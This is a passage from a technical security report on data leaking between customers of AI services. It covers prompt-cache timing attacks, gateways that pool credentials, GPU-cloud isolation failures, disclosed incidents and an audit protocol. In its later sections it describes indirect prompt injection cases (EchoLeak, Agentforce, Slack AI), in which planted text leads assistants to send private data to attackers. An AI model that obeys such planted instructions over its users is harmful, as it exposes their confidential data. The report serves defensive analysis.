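CacheSolidarity and Mirage handle coalitions better because they track the text instead of the user. In CacheSolidarity, the system marks an opening when the first outsider uses it, and the next outsider can't reuse anything the owner wrote after it. A hundred Birch accounts therefore get one guess between them instead of 100. In Mirage, all accounts use up the same count. This prevents a coalition from rebuilding a long prompt, but the coalition could deliberately slow down honest users by using up the count for an opening they need.

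Neither defence stops an attacker who needs only one guess. Pennas and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of prompts could be guessed correctly on the first try, but they used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a current model would probably do better. Someone with a copy of the closure memo doesn't need to guess. When Sun and Xiao attacked CacheSolidarity with a complete candidate text, their advantage was about 0.98. The marks also leak information, because a mark left by the victim's request changes how much of a later request the server can reuse. The attack on the marks had an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

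CacheSolidarity can also turn itself off when traffic is so heavy that hits and misses take about the same time. Sun and Xiao tested it with protection always on. Their other results suggest that turning protection off under heavy traffic is risky, because requests queued behind a guess can reveal a hit even when the reply to the guess no longer does.

Mirage may have a similar gap. It holds back the reply but lets the GPU go on to the next request at full speed, so the requests behind the guess should still finish early. Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but they simulated a defense that perfectly hides the reply to the guess, and their attack still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99.

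### Why delays do not solve the problem

A provider could add a random delay to every reply, not only to suspicious ones. Suppose a hit makes the requests behind it finish s milliseconds earlier, the delays follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the attacker compares the average times of two groups of L requests, one before the guess and one after it. If we ignore the server's own variation, Sun and Xiao's formula guarantees

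`advantage ≥ 2Φ( s / (2σ · √(2/L)) ) − 1`

With s = 10 and σ = 20, the advantage is at least 0.14 for one request in each group, 0.38 for eight and 0.68 for 32. Averaging L delays reduces the noise by a factor of √L, which also helps a coalition in Burnat's analysis. Here, extra accounts help by allowing a larger burst.

Sun and Xiao needed random delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply to bring the attacker's advantage down to 0.1 on an idle server. Those delays are longer than the time a typical cache hit saves, so customers would be better off with separate caches.

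They also prove a limit that applies to every defence. Let a be the largest advantage that the provider allows an attacker, w the number of other accounts that wrote a piece of shared text, and R the range of possible reply times. For a customer within the rate limits, sharing that text can improve the average reply time by at most

`gain ≤ R × w × a`

If R is one second and a is 0.01, text from one other account can save a customer at most 10 milliseconds on average, and text from ten accounts at most 100. If a is zero, the customer saves no time. The provider can still save computation by reusing the text, as long as it delays every reply until the reply would have been ready without the cache.

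Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust each other, set by whoever knows who belongs in which. Here that is Acme, because the provider can't tell Acme's directors from its engineers. If Acme used one salt for the directors and another for everyone else, the engineer with a copy of the memo could no longer test the directors' prompts, but the directors would still get faster replies from each other's cached prompts.

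## Measurements of live services

The laboratory attacks on shared caches ran on servers the researchers had set up themselves. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial model providers for the same weakness in September and October 2024. They used ordinary customer access and played both victim and attacker, so they never probed a real customer's prompts.

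### Detecting a shared cache from outside

For each provider, the researchers collected two sets of response times. One set came from random prompts that nobody had sent before, which could not be in any cache. The other came from prompts whose opening the "victim" had just sent. If victim and attacker shared a cache, the second set should differ from the first. The researchers compared them with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

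`D = max over t of | F_hit(t) − F_miss(t) |`

Here F(t) is the share of replies that have arrived by time t. The researchers counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 response times in each set, D has to reach about 0.28, as it does if 60% of the replies in one set have arrived by some moment but only 32% of those in the other. False alarms are practically impossible at this threshold, but the test can miss weak or occasional sharing, so a negative result does not prove that a provider separates its customers.

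The researchers ran the test with the attacker and victim in one account, in two accounts of the same organisation, and in two different organisations. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, and at seven of those, including OpenAI, all users shared the cache. An external attacker with a new account could therefore check whether somebody had recently sent a given text, but could not practically reconstruct an unknown prompt.

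At OpenAI, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model. Cache hits also revealed that later words in a text don't affect how the model processes earlier ones, since otherwise it couldn't reuse its work on a shared opening. OpenAI had not published this about the model.

At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported their findings to them. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have since separated their caches by account or organisation. The figure of seven out of 17 therefore describes the market in late 2024 and is too high for today.

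### The same providers behind an intermediary

Separation by organisation protects Acme from Birch only if the provider can tell the two firms apart. Many customers now reach models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. By default, OpenRouter forwards a customer's request with OpenRouter's own credentials, but customers can supply their own key for a provider instead.

Fahey tested three providers between 12 November and 8 December 2025, with one model from each. The six set-ups were direct access, OpenRouter using its own credentials, and OpenRouter using the customer's key, each with one account and with two. Each set-up had 250 pairs of measurements, for a total of about 9,000 requests. The prompts were 4,096 tokens of random letters, and the attacker's version matched the victim's for the first 3,891 tokens. Fahey timed the replies and also read the count of cached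 tokens that some providers return with each answer. The next table gives the results for two different accounts.

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's credentials | Customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cached tokens reported at a rate of 100% | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Replies 42 milliseconds faster on average, far beyond chance | No sharing detected |
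| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cached tokens reported in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

The results for Groq and Fireworks are clear. The OpenAI result is weaker than Fahey makes it sound, because cached tokens appeared in only 12 of 250 requests (4.8%), and the study's own rule requires them in more than half. Some sharing probably took place, since nobody else would have sent the same 3,891 random letters. The rate may be low because OpenAI keeps its caches on individual machines and the two accounts' requests often went to different ones.

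In one case, response time was a misleading sign of caching. With a single Groq account and direct access, prompts that Groq reported as cached took 766 milliseconds on average, while uncached ones took 460. An attacker who assumed that faster replies came from the cache would have been wrong, but could have identified cached prompts from the reported token count.

Fahey informed OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access.

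### Why strangers end up as one organisation

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, installed five open-source gateways and connected them to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none gave each customer a separate credential with the model provider. Because customers shared one credential, all five gateways let one customer detect another's cached prompts at both providers.

Their test takes four requests. Suppose Acme and Birch use the same gateway:

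| Request | Cached tokens if they share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Acme sends a long random text | 0 | 0 |
| Birch sends the same text | Many | 0 |
| Acme sends it again | Many | Many |
| Birch sends an unrelated text | 0 | 0 |

Only the second row distinguishes the two cases. The third confirms that caching works, since Birch would also get a zero if it didn't. The fourth rules out a provider that reports cached tokens for every request. The order matters because Birch's own request puts the text in the cache.

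The researchers picked OpenRouter models by weekly traffic before they knew any results, and their tests covered 80.5% of the eligible volume. One account could detect another's prompts on 12 of 28 model labels, which carried 33.7% of that volume. The exposed share of traffic may be smaller, because requests under one label can take several routes, and some routes may keep customers apart.

Customers of an intermediary therefore often appear to the model provider as one organisation. In that case, separation by organisation puts strangers in the same tenant. OpenRouter reports 10 million users, so what the provider treats as one tenant can be very different from a company and its staff.

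Gateway operators can't easily fix this by registering more organisations. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI does not let customers buy additional organisations for themselves, and Anthropic allows 100 workspaces, or subdivisions, per organisation. If a gateway has more customers than separate caches, some customers must share one. A gateway limited to 100 workspaces reaches this point with its 101st customer.

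Acme could be using an intermediary without knowing it. If its document service provider uses a generator from OpenAI or Anthropic and sends every tenant's prompts under one organisation, Acme and Birch may share a cache even though the provider keeps their indexes separate. Chaining gateways adds more chances for error. In the tests, one gateway labelled its customers correctly, but a second gateway behind it replaced those labels with its own, which brought the leak back.

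### How much an intermediary's customers can learn

A hit doesn't show which of the gateway's customers sent the text. This may not matter to an attacker with an alleged copy of Acme's closure memo, since few other firms would have a reason to send it.

Providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, but an attacker can still test a short guess because most AI agents start every prompt with a long, public set of instructions. The attacker can put the guess after these instructions and easily exceed the minimum. Sun and colleagues collected 17 such openings from three coding tools, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and each had at least 1,559 tokens that an attacker could reproduce exactly.

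Recovering unknown text is much harder. Sun and colleagues did so on one live route, recovering eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted. The target held 16 bits of information, as much as a random number between 1 and 65,536. This shows that the method can work on a live service, but they recovered far less than the whole prompts reconstructed in laboratory attacks. The method also required stable routing, precise counts and enough requests before the entry expired. They warn against treating these conditions as protection, because a provider can change any of them for reasons unrelated to security.

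### Cache separation in the providers' documents

OpenAI and Anthropic both state that different organisations never share a cache. They draw the finer boundaries differently.

| Service | Who can share a cache | Minimum time an entry stays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | One organisation | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
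| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | One organisation within one processing region | 30 minutes or 12 hours |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and the third from OpenAI. If a firm puts its directors and engineers in separate workspaces, their caches are therefore separate on Anthropic's own API but not on Amazon Bedrock. Groq and Fireworks also document that they separate caches by organisation, and Sun and Xiao note that Fireworks gives timing attacks as the reason.

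OpenAI offers a label called `prompt_cache_key` for companies that serve many customers through one organisation. It says that using a different key for each customer helps prevent customers from probing each other's cache hits. Fahey had considered the key only a routing hint, which would make sharing less likely but still possible. OpenAI now goes further, saying that the key "separates cache reuse between groups of requests". But the key is optional, and OpenAI presents it mainly as a way to explain each customer's bill. A gateway would also have to set the key from the customer's login, because if customers could choose their own keys, Birch could enter Acme's.

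OpenRouter has part of what such a scheme needs. According to its *User Tracking* page, an application can attach an identifier for each of its users, which OpenRouter mixes into a scrambled identity that it passes to the provider. The stated purposes are to keep one user's abuse from getting others blocked and to improve the application's reports. A model provider could also use that identity to separate caches, but the page doesn't say that any provider will. According to OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* page, the gateway sends later requests in a conversation to the same provider, which raises the number of cache hits. That page doesn't mention separating customers' caches.

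Separating customers' caches can add little to costs. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests, letting all customers share the cached public instructions at the start of a prompt and separating only what followed. Modelled costs rose by 1.7 to 2.5%. The increase was small because much of an agent's prompt is identical for every customer.

The documents also show how an attacker who shares a cache could detect hits without timing responses. Both companies return the number of cached tokens with each reply and charge less for those tokens, down to a fortieth of the normal input price for Anthropic's most expensive models. Adding random delays would therefore not hide hits from a customer who can see the token counts or the charges.

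Other design choices make guessing harder. Anthropic stores an entry only at points the customer marks, or at the end of the last suitable block of text, and a later request must match everything up to that point. OpenAI's recent models work similarly. An attacker who guesses a memo word by word would get no signal until the guess reached the next stored point, so this approach should usually fail. These choices don't hinder someone who already has the whole text. Long entry lifetimes help that person, because a 12-hour entry made in the morning may still be there in the evening.

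### Isolation failures at companies that rent out GPUs

Model providers often run on rented machines, so their customers also depend on how well those machines are isolated. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis of "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. From April to July 2026, the firm tested 32 clusters at 25 neoclouds in depth. The testers tried known flaws, some public for over three years, to see whether each provider had fixed them.

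| Weakness | What a tester with a customer's access could do | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers on the same machines, with software over two years out of date | Run code in another customer's environment | One |
| A monitoring password valid for every customer | Read all customers' logs and usage figures | One |
| Wrong keys on the internal network | List other machines on the network, 532 in one case and 80 in the other | Two |
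| An Nvidia flaw that was fixed in 2025 | Break out of a container, the sealed package a program runs in, and control the virtual machine around it | Several |
| A way into the separate computer on the network card | Possibly change the rules that keep customers apart | At least one |

The first case is the most serious for AI services. One of the other tenants on those machines was a well-known company that sold access to open models, directly and through OpenRouter. To demonstrate the flaw, the testers attacked a second account that the provider had set up for them. They didn't read that company's traffic, but judged that anyone on the same machines could have. An attacker could also have changed the models' replies. If a customer's AI agent runs commands from those replies without asking, the attacker could take over the customer's computer.

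Acme may not know of the GPU company, because its document service may buy from a gateway, which buys from a model provider, which rents machines from the GPU company. The attacker needs an account only with the GPU company. Neither the access check on Acme's index nor a separate cache for each tenant would help, because the attacker controls the machine on which the prompts appear.

The monitoring case exposed less. The testers saw project names, the number of requests to language models and how busy each GPU was, but they do not report seeing any prompts or documents. They could still identify customers, which included banks, telephone companies and the intelligence agency of a large country. In the Nvidia case, the testers escaped the container but got no further than the virtual machine, a second barrier they may not have tried to break.

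These findings prove that such failures exist at companies that sell to AI firms, but they don't show how common each one is. Nanos and colleagues leave most of the failing providers unnamed and don't say how many failed each check, so no published figure supports the "most" in the title. Only paying subscribers can read the final part of the article. The sample is also unusual because the companies had supplied the clusters for a public ranking. That may have encouraged them to take extra care, although one blamed a missing network key on the rush to prepare the machines for the test. All the providers either confirmed in writing that they had fixed the problems or let the testers check, so an attacker could not count on finding the same problems today.

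### The number and price of accounts

Each of these measurements needed at most two accounts, one for each role. Under the √k rule, larger numbers of accounts matter when many can query one index, and published cases show that a single party can hold thousands of accounts.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many accounts to look like ordinary customers. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated clients. The campaigns collected Claude's answers as training material to copy its behaviour. Because they did not read other customers' data,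 they are evidence about the size of coalitions but not about leaks between tenants.

Fake accounts on other kinds of services are cheap. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought more than 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, typically for about four cents each. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, tracked what sellers charge to get a new account past a text-message check. The average was $0.26 with an American phone number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. At the American price, 20,000 checks would cost $5,200. An AI provider that also asks for a payment card or a company registration would raise the price, but neither study measured by how much.

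Twenty thousand accounts would defeat the noise in Burnat's analysis if they could all query Acme's index. With the larger amount of noise, which makes the search useless, the averaging attack would be right 98% of the time, compared with 52% for ten accounts. But the accounts for sale are outsiders' accounts. Acme's own administrators create the logins that reach its index, so an external attacker can't buy insider accounts for a few cents each.

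Cheap accounts are more useful against shared components because the attacker needs fewer of them. Sun and Xiao estimate that the burst of requests needed to test a 1,024-token text on a busy server would require either one account with an allowance of about 3,000 requests a minute or a few ordinary accounts.

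## Incidents and disclosed flaws, 2023 to 2026

For almost two weeks in 2026, some customers of Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running AI models, received replies that contained text from other customers' requests. According to Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on 26 October, a configuration mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source program that served the model. Gu, Fahey and others had measured live services using prompts they planted themselves, whereas this incident exposed text from real customers.

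### Leftover text in GPU memory

Workers AI runs GLM-5.3 on two groups of GPUs. The first group processes the prompt and fills the KV cache, and the second uses that cache to generate the reply. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, explains that the service leaves the contents of a page of cache memory in place after a request and overwrites them later, as serving programs usually do to save time.

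Memory is scarce on such machines. In Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, an earlier post, the company describes compressing both the cache and the model to make GLM fit. GLM-5.3 accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the first group of GPUs had cache space for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this before the launch on 27 August and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang handled them differently:

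1. It marked the prompt as rejected and put a placeholder of one token in its place.
2. A later step checked only whether the request had finished, so the rejected request went on.
3. The first group of GPUs wrote one page of cache, but the second group read every page that SGLang had reserved for the original prompt.
4. The other pages still held data from earlier requests. The model wrote a fluent reply from it, and the customer's software received the usual code for success.

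Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's count of 155 affected replies, all to prompts above the limit. This count does not measure how many customers had text leaked, since one reply could contain text from several customers.

Any customer who sent a long enough prompt could have caused the leak, so Acme's colleagues, Birch and the holder of a resold account all had the same opportunity. None of them could choose whose data they received, because the reply drew on whatever the memory had last held. Someone with ten accounts could have sent more long prompts and collected more leftover data than someone with one, but still could not have targeted Acme's closure memo.

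Using a salt to give each customer a separate cache would probably not have helped, because a salt controls which stored text a new prompt can match. These requests read other customers' pages without matching any stored text.

Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security firm Knostic, reported the leak on 8 September. The next day Cloudflare reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and withdrew the model from public use. It restored the model that evening with more cache space and a patched version of SGLang. Cloudflare's pre-launch tests had checked status codes and speed, but not whether the answers made sense. Cloudflare found no evidence of deliberate exploitation, and the affected requests looked like ordinary work with long documents.

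### Cancelled requests

On the same day as Cloudflare, the SGLang team published a post about a wider group of faults, which Cornelißen summarises. If a user cancels a request while the first group of GPUs is still sending its cache to the second, the last of the data may arrive after the second group has reassigned that memory, and end up in another customer's request. Default configurations had this weakness from early 2025.

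The faults affect only installations that split the work between servers and use one of three programs to transfer the cache. The team had released most of the fixes by 19 October, but older branches of SGLang will not get them, so a provider on an old branch has to move to a newer one.

Cancelled requests also caused a leak at ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, when some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. According to OpenAI's account from that week, ChatGPT kept frequently used data in Redis, a fast store shared by all users, and sent many users' requests over the same connections. Each connection returned answers in the order the requests arrived. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed on the connection and went to the next request, which could belong to somebody else. A change that morning had sharply increased the number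 of cancellations.

The leak may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. As with GLM-5.3, anyone could have received the data, but only by chance.

ChatGPT's software had requested the right person's record each time but did not check whose record came back. OpenAI added that check as part of the repair. A page of KV cache is harder to check because it consists of numbers with no owner's name attached. SGLang has an option that compares checksums of the cache before and after the transfer. It is off by default because it slows the server, and it does not yet work with every type of model.

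### Missing separation between tenants

In May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, launched a server that lets AI assistants search and edit customers' projects. On 4 June the company discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data to the server's users in other organisations. The bug affected about 1,000 customers, and Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks. It reported no sign that anyone had exploited the bug.

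This bug gave customers something close to same-index access, with no noise to average out. A customer who noticed it could have read other organisations' task descriptions or comments directly, and having more accounts would mainly have let them read more.

Two more disclosures of cross-tenant flaws followed in 2026, one in June about Dify, a platform for building RAG applications, and one in September about Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant.

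### Services that run customers' code

Some AI services let customers run their own programs, which gives a cross-tenant attacker much more freedom than a search box does. In 2024 the security firm Wiz described a flaw at Replicate, which hosts models for its customers. Wiz's researchers uploaded a model that ran their own code, and the code could reach a connection to a queue holding many customers' requests. They could have used it to read other customers' prompts and change the results. Replicate's systems treated the connection as trustworthy because only Replicate's software was supposed to use it. Replicate fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it privately, and neither company reported any abuse.

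Anyone who could upload a model could have done the same, so an external attacker with a new account had as much access as an established customer. Permissions on the victims' own documents would not have protected them, because the queued prompts already contained whatever text the customers had sent.

In September 2026, Check Point, another security firm, reported that data could leak between ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT runs each account's code in a separate sandbox, but sandboxes of different accounts could exchange data through a shared service that supplies software packages. The attacker also had to get an instruction, called a planted prompt, into the victim's conversation. The victim's sandbox could then leave data in the shared service for the attacker's sandbox to collect.

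The access check would not flag such an attack, because the victim's own session reads the victim's own files. The separation fails afterwards, when the data leaves the sandbox. The attacker needs only one account, which can belong to any organisation.

Storage, like GPU memory, can expose one customer's leftover data to another. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed on 24 September that its Containers product, which runs customers' programs, could expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk. Researchers at the firm Accomplish found the flaw. Containers is a general cloud product, but an AI service that runs many customers' code on reused disks faces the same risk.

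### Outsiders who need no account

In the simplest failures, the system has no access check. In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz made contact. In October 2026, a similar disclosure described storage that outsiders could reach without an account at 302.ai, a platform that gives customers access to many AI models.

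In such cases, all three attackers (an Acme employee, a Birch employee and a stranger) can read the same files, regardless of the number of accounts. The logs are also outside the index, so a company could enforce every permission on its documents and still have the text of its prompts exposed.

Two cases involved actual theft. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft, whose AI chat agent Drift connected to its customers' other business systems. An access token is data that proves a program has permission to connect. The attackers used the tokens to copy data from the Salesforce customer databases of more than 700 organisations, according to Google's security researchers. The shared component was Salesloft's collection of tokens. Salesforce's check worked as designed in accepting the tokens, which were genuine, but it could not detect that the wrong program was using them.

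The second theft, in November 2026, began with another flaw in SGLang. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an outsider used the flaw to run code on one of the servers where the company processes customers' prompts, and from there reached other parts of its infrastructure.

| Data | What the intruder did or could have done |
|---|---|
| Names, email addresses and some plan and balance details of about 100 users | Downloaded them |
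| Chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system | Retrieved them |
| Access keys of two customers | Could have read them in the logs; NEAR AI has cancelled them |
| Requests that the server was processing on 8 November | Could have watched them |

The last row includes requests in NEAR AI's confidential mode. Confidential computing uses special hardware to stop even the machine's operator from reading a program's memory. But the serving program has to read prompts to answer them, so someone who takes control of that program may be able to read them too. NEAR AI found no indication that the intruder had opened stored conversations or uploaded files in its chat product.

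The Cloudflare and NEAR AI cases involved different flaws in the same open-source program. Companies that share no machines can therefore have the same weakness, and a customer who changes providers may still depend on the same code. The same applies to the container software in the survey of GPU clouds by Nanos and colleagues.

### Permission to write into an index

An access check usually controls who may read a document but not who may add one to the index, and nearly anyone can add to some indexes. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a user's emails, so any outsider who knows the user's address can add text to what Copilot searches.

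In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security published an attack on Copilot that it called EchoLeak. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the victim later asks Copilot a question about work, its search retrieves the email along with internal documents. Following the instructions, the model picks out sensitive text from those documents and puts it into a web address in its answer. When the victim's device loads an image from that address, the text goes to the attacker.

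The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft had several defences, including a filter for hidden instructions and restrictions on outside links, but the attack bypassed each of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instructions in something the model will read instead of typing them to the model directly. It works because a language model receives the user's question, the retrieved documents and any instructions in them as one stretch of text. Nothing in that text reliably separates a user's order from a sentence in an email that looks like one. In the Microsoft researchers' example, Bob exploits the same weakness by hiding an instruction in a meeting request.

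The access check does not prevent the leak, because it correctly limits an Acme employee's question to Acme's index, which now includes a passage the attacker wrote. The leak happens through the employee's query, so Burnat's result of zero for outsiders does not cover it.

| Attacker | Can query Acme's index | Can add text to it |
|---|---|---|
| Same-tenant | Yes | Yes, through shared folders, chat channels and emails |
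| Cross-tenant | No | Yes, if the index includes emails, calendar invitations or documents from outside |
| External | No | The same as the cross-tenant attacker, often with no account |

Attackers can use web forms as well as email to give instructions to an AI agent. In September 2025 the security firm Noma described such an attack on Agentforce, a Salesforce product that lets companies build AI agents. Noma's researchers put instructions in a web form for potential customers, whose entries go into the company's customer database. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the new entry, the agent sent other customer data to an outside website. Salesforce limited which websites the agent could contact, but one on the approved list no longer had an owner, and the researchers bought its address for about $5. Salesforce then tightened the restrictions on where agents could send data.

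Both attacks work only if the search selects the attacker's text, and the attacker can make that more likely by planting passages on many topics. Using more email addresses may help get more of these passages past spam filters, so a coalition can be useful even though none of its members can query the index.

In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, proposed a model for protecting data from corruption. One of its rules is that a trusted program must not read data from a less trusted source. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent EchoLeak by stopping an assistant with access to Acme's files from reading any email from outside. But customers buy such assistants partly to summarise their email.

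A less strict version would let the assistant read outside emails or internal files, but not both for the same answer. An employee could then not use it to compare a supplier's offer with Acme's budget. The participant check that the Microsoft researchers propose has a similar drawback. If the sender of every retrieved email counted as a participant, one newsletter among the results could block almost all of Acme's own documents.

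Providers can also control what leaves the system. If an answer cannot load outside images or contact unfamiliar websites, the attacker doesn't receive the text even if the model follows the planted instructions. Enforcing this is easier than recognising every malicious sentence. It does not protect against a reply that the victim sends willingly, such as Alice's email with the revenue figure hidden in the date. Lists of permitted websites can also go out of date, as the Agentforce case shows.

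### Colleagues as attackers

Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's chat messages, had one of the few documented flaws that a colleague could have exploited. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that a workspace member could post an instruction in a public channel that nobody else had joined. Slack AI searches all public channels, so it could find the instruction when another member asked about something in a private channel. Its answer then included a link with the private information in the URL, and clicking the link sent that information to the attacker.

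The victim had permission to read both messages, so the read check worked correctly. The attacker also had permission to post in the public channel. Slack confirmed that someone with an account in the same workspace could have used the method to trick colleagues. It released a fix and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The attack could expose documents that the attacker's own searches cannot reach. For example, an Acme engineer who cannot retrieve the directors' closure memo could post an instruction and wait for a director to ask the assistant about plant closures. Even if a company sets read permissions correctly, staff who can write to a shared index may be able to reach restricted documents through colleagues who can read them.

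Permissions that are too broad in the first place are probably a more common problem. In November 2024 *Business Insider* reported that companies using Microsoft's Copilot had found ordinary employees could see personnel documents and their chief executives' emails. Copilot had followed the permissions it was given. Employees previously had to know where a badly protected file was or come across it by accident, but Copilot let them get at its contents by asking a plain question.

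This report relied partly on an unnamed Microsoft employee and did not count the companies or specify what any particular person had read. It is credible, since Microsoft itself has published advice on "oversharing", but it does not document deliberate misuse. Public cases of employees knowingly using an assistant to search colleagues' files are rare, and none of the cases described here involves a group of insiders combining noisy answers as in Burnat's analysis.

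Companies have little reason to publish incidents in which employees misuse an internal AI assistant. Outside researchers can test a commercial product from their own accounts, but they cannot see what a company's employees ask its assistant. If an employee had permission to read the file, the logs contain only a normal question and answer, and the company would need to know why the employee asked to recognize misuse.

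### Leaks that nobody noticed or reported

In most of these cases somebody other than the provider noticed the problem first, and few involved known abuse.

| Case | Who could have exploited it | Who found it | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT histories, March 2023 | Any user, but only by chance | Users | None reported |
| Slack AI, August 2024 | A colleague | Outside researchers | None found |
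| Asana, June 2025 | Another customer of the same server | Asana | None reported |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Anyone able to email the victim | Outside researchers | None, according to Microsoft |
| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Any customer, but only by chance | An outside researcher | None found |
| NEAR AI, November 2026 | An outsider | NEAR AI | Theft of data |

At both Salesloft and NEAR AI, the thieves broke into the provider's systems or used stolen tokens. Attacks through ordinary accounts may be more common than these incidents suggest. A break-in leaves traces such as unfamiliar logins and large downloads, whereas someone who asks 30 plausible questions to test whether the service holds a certain document looks like any other user.

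Leaks can also look like ordinary language model mistakes. A user of SGLang reported the fault behind the GLM-5.3 leak on 6 July 2026, seven weeks before Cloudflare launched the model. According to Cornelißen, the user described it as meaningless output, not a leak. Someone who receives a strange passage may assume the model invented it, and only the customer who wrote the passage could recognise it for certain.

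Cloudflare could count the affected replies because the bug occurred only above a known prompt length. There were 155, which limits how much anyone can have learned, whatever their intentions. Replies affected by the faults with cancelled requests are harder to identify because those faults depend on exactly when a user cancels. The faults existed in default configurations for well over a year, and a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that a provider leaked nothing.

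Public notices can make leaks harder to recognise. Digital Matters points out that on 9 September Cloudflare's status page described the GLM-5.3 incident as "increased errors" and did not mention customers' data. Cloudflare published its full explanation almost seven weeks later, at the same time as SGLang published its own. Such a delay gives other users of a program time to install a fix before attackers learn about the flaw, but affected customers do not know that they should look for consequences. Neither Digital Matters nor Cornelißen found any statement from Cloudflare that it had contacted the affected customers.

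The security vendor cside describes an unresolved case in which users of Anthropic's Claude models reported replies that seemed to contain other customers' work. The public notice called the incident "elevated errors". Anthropic has not confirmed that any data passed between customers. Data may have leaked, or the model may have written about an unrelated task, and the users' reports alone cannot show which.

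The number of disclosures is a poor measure of how often leaks happen. Researchers tend to test well-known products, and companies that pay for reports of flaws receive more reports. A provider with no disclosed incidents may have good security, may have few people looking for flaws, or may not publish the flaws that are found. Estimating a rate requires the number of services tested, the number of requests examined and the number of failures found, and incident reports seldom give the first two.

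## Audits and limits on what a group of accounts can learn

An audit can supply the failure rate that incident reports lack, because the auditor knows how many records it checked. Burnat proposes an audit for the retrieval step of a RAG service that adds noise. The provider proves to an outside verifier, such as a regulator or a customer's representative, that it followed its own rules, without showing the verifier any documents. The verifier reports either a failure or a pass with an upper limit on the joint ε.

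### From commitments to a verdict

Before an audit window opens, the provider publishes commitments. A commitment is a short code computed from data. It doesn't reveal the data, but it will no longer match if the provider later changes the data. The provider commits to the embedder, to the vectors in each tenant's index and to its privacy policy, which states each account's ε, the amount of noise and the largest coalition the guarantee covers. It also commits to a secret random seed, from which its software computes all the noise. The verifier learns how many documents Acme has, but not their contents.

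During the window, the provider makes a zero-knowledge proof for every query. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For each query it establishes four facts:

1. The service used the committed embedder.
2. The noise came from the committed seed and the record of this query.
3. The service added the noise to the scores of the committed index before it chose the top K documents.
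4. All the documents came from the index of the caller's own tenant.

The seed has to stay secret even after the window closes, because anyone who knew it could compute the noise, subtract it and recover the true scores. An audit that revealed the seed would therefore remove the privacy it was meant to certify.

The provider records each query in a public ledger that it can extend but not rewrite. Each entry contains codes for the query and the result, and the account that sent the query gets a signed receipt. A user whose receipt has no matching entry can prove that the provider left one out. The protocol assumes that at least one honest account hands in its receipts. But colluding accounts have no reason to hand in theirs, so a dishonest provider could leave out their queries and probably not be caught.

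After the window closes, the provider runs an agreed program that groups accounts with similar queries. The provider then proves that it ran the program on the queries in the ledger. The estimated coalition size is the number of accounts in the largest group.

The verifier then checks the commitments, the proofs, the ledger and the receipts, and compares the largest group with the declared cap, k_max. If everything is in order, it reports a pass with a bound whose leading term is

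`ε_audit ≈ √k_max · ε · √( ln(1/δ_c) / ln(1/δ) )`, where `δ_c = δ_policy − k_max · δ`

Here δ_policy is the failure probability the provider declares for the whole coalition. With a cap of ten, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and δ_policy = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the leading term is 2.9 and the residual adds 0.7.

The formula uses the declared cap on coalition size, not the detector's estimate, so a detector error doesn't change the bound. But an error can mean that the bound doesn't apply, because the guarantee holds only if the real coalition is no larger than the cap.

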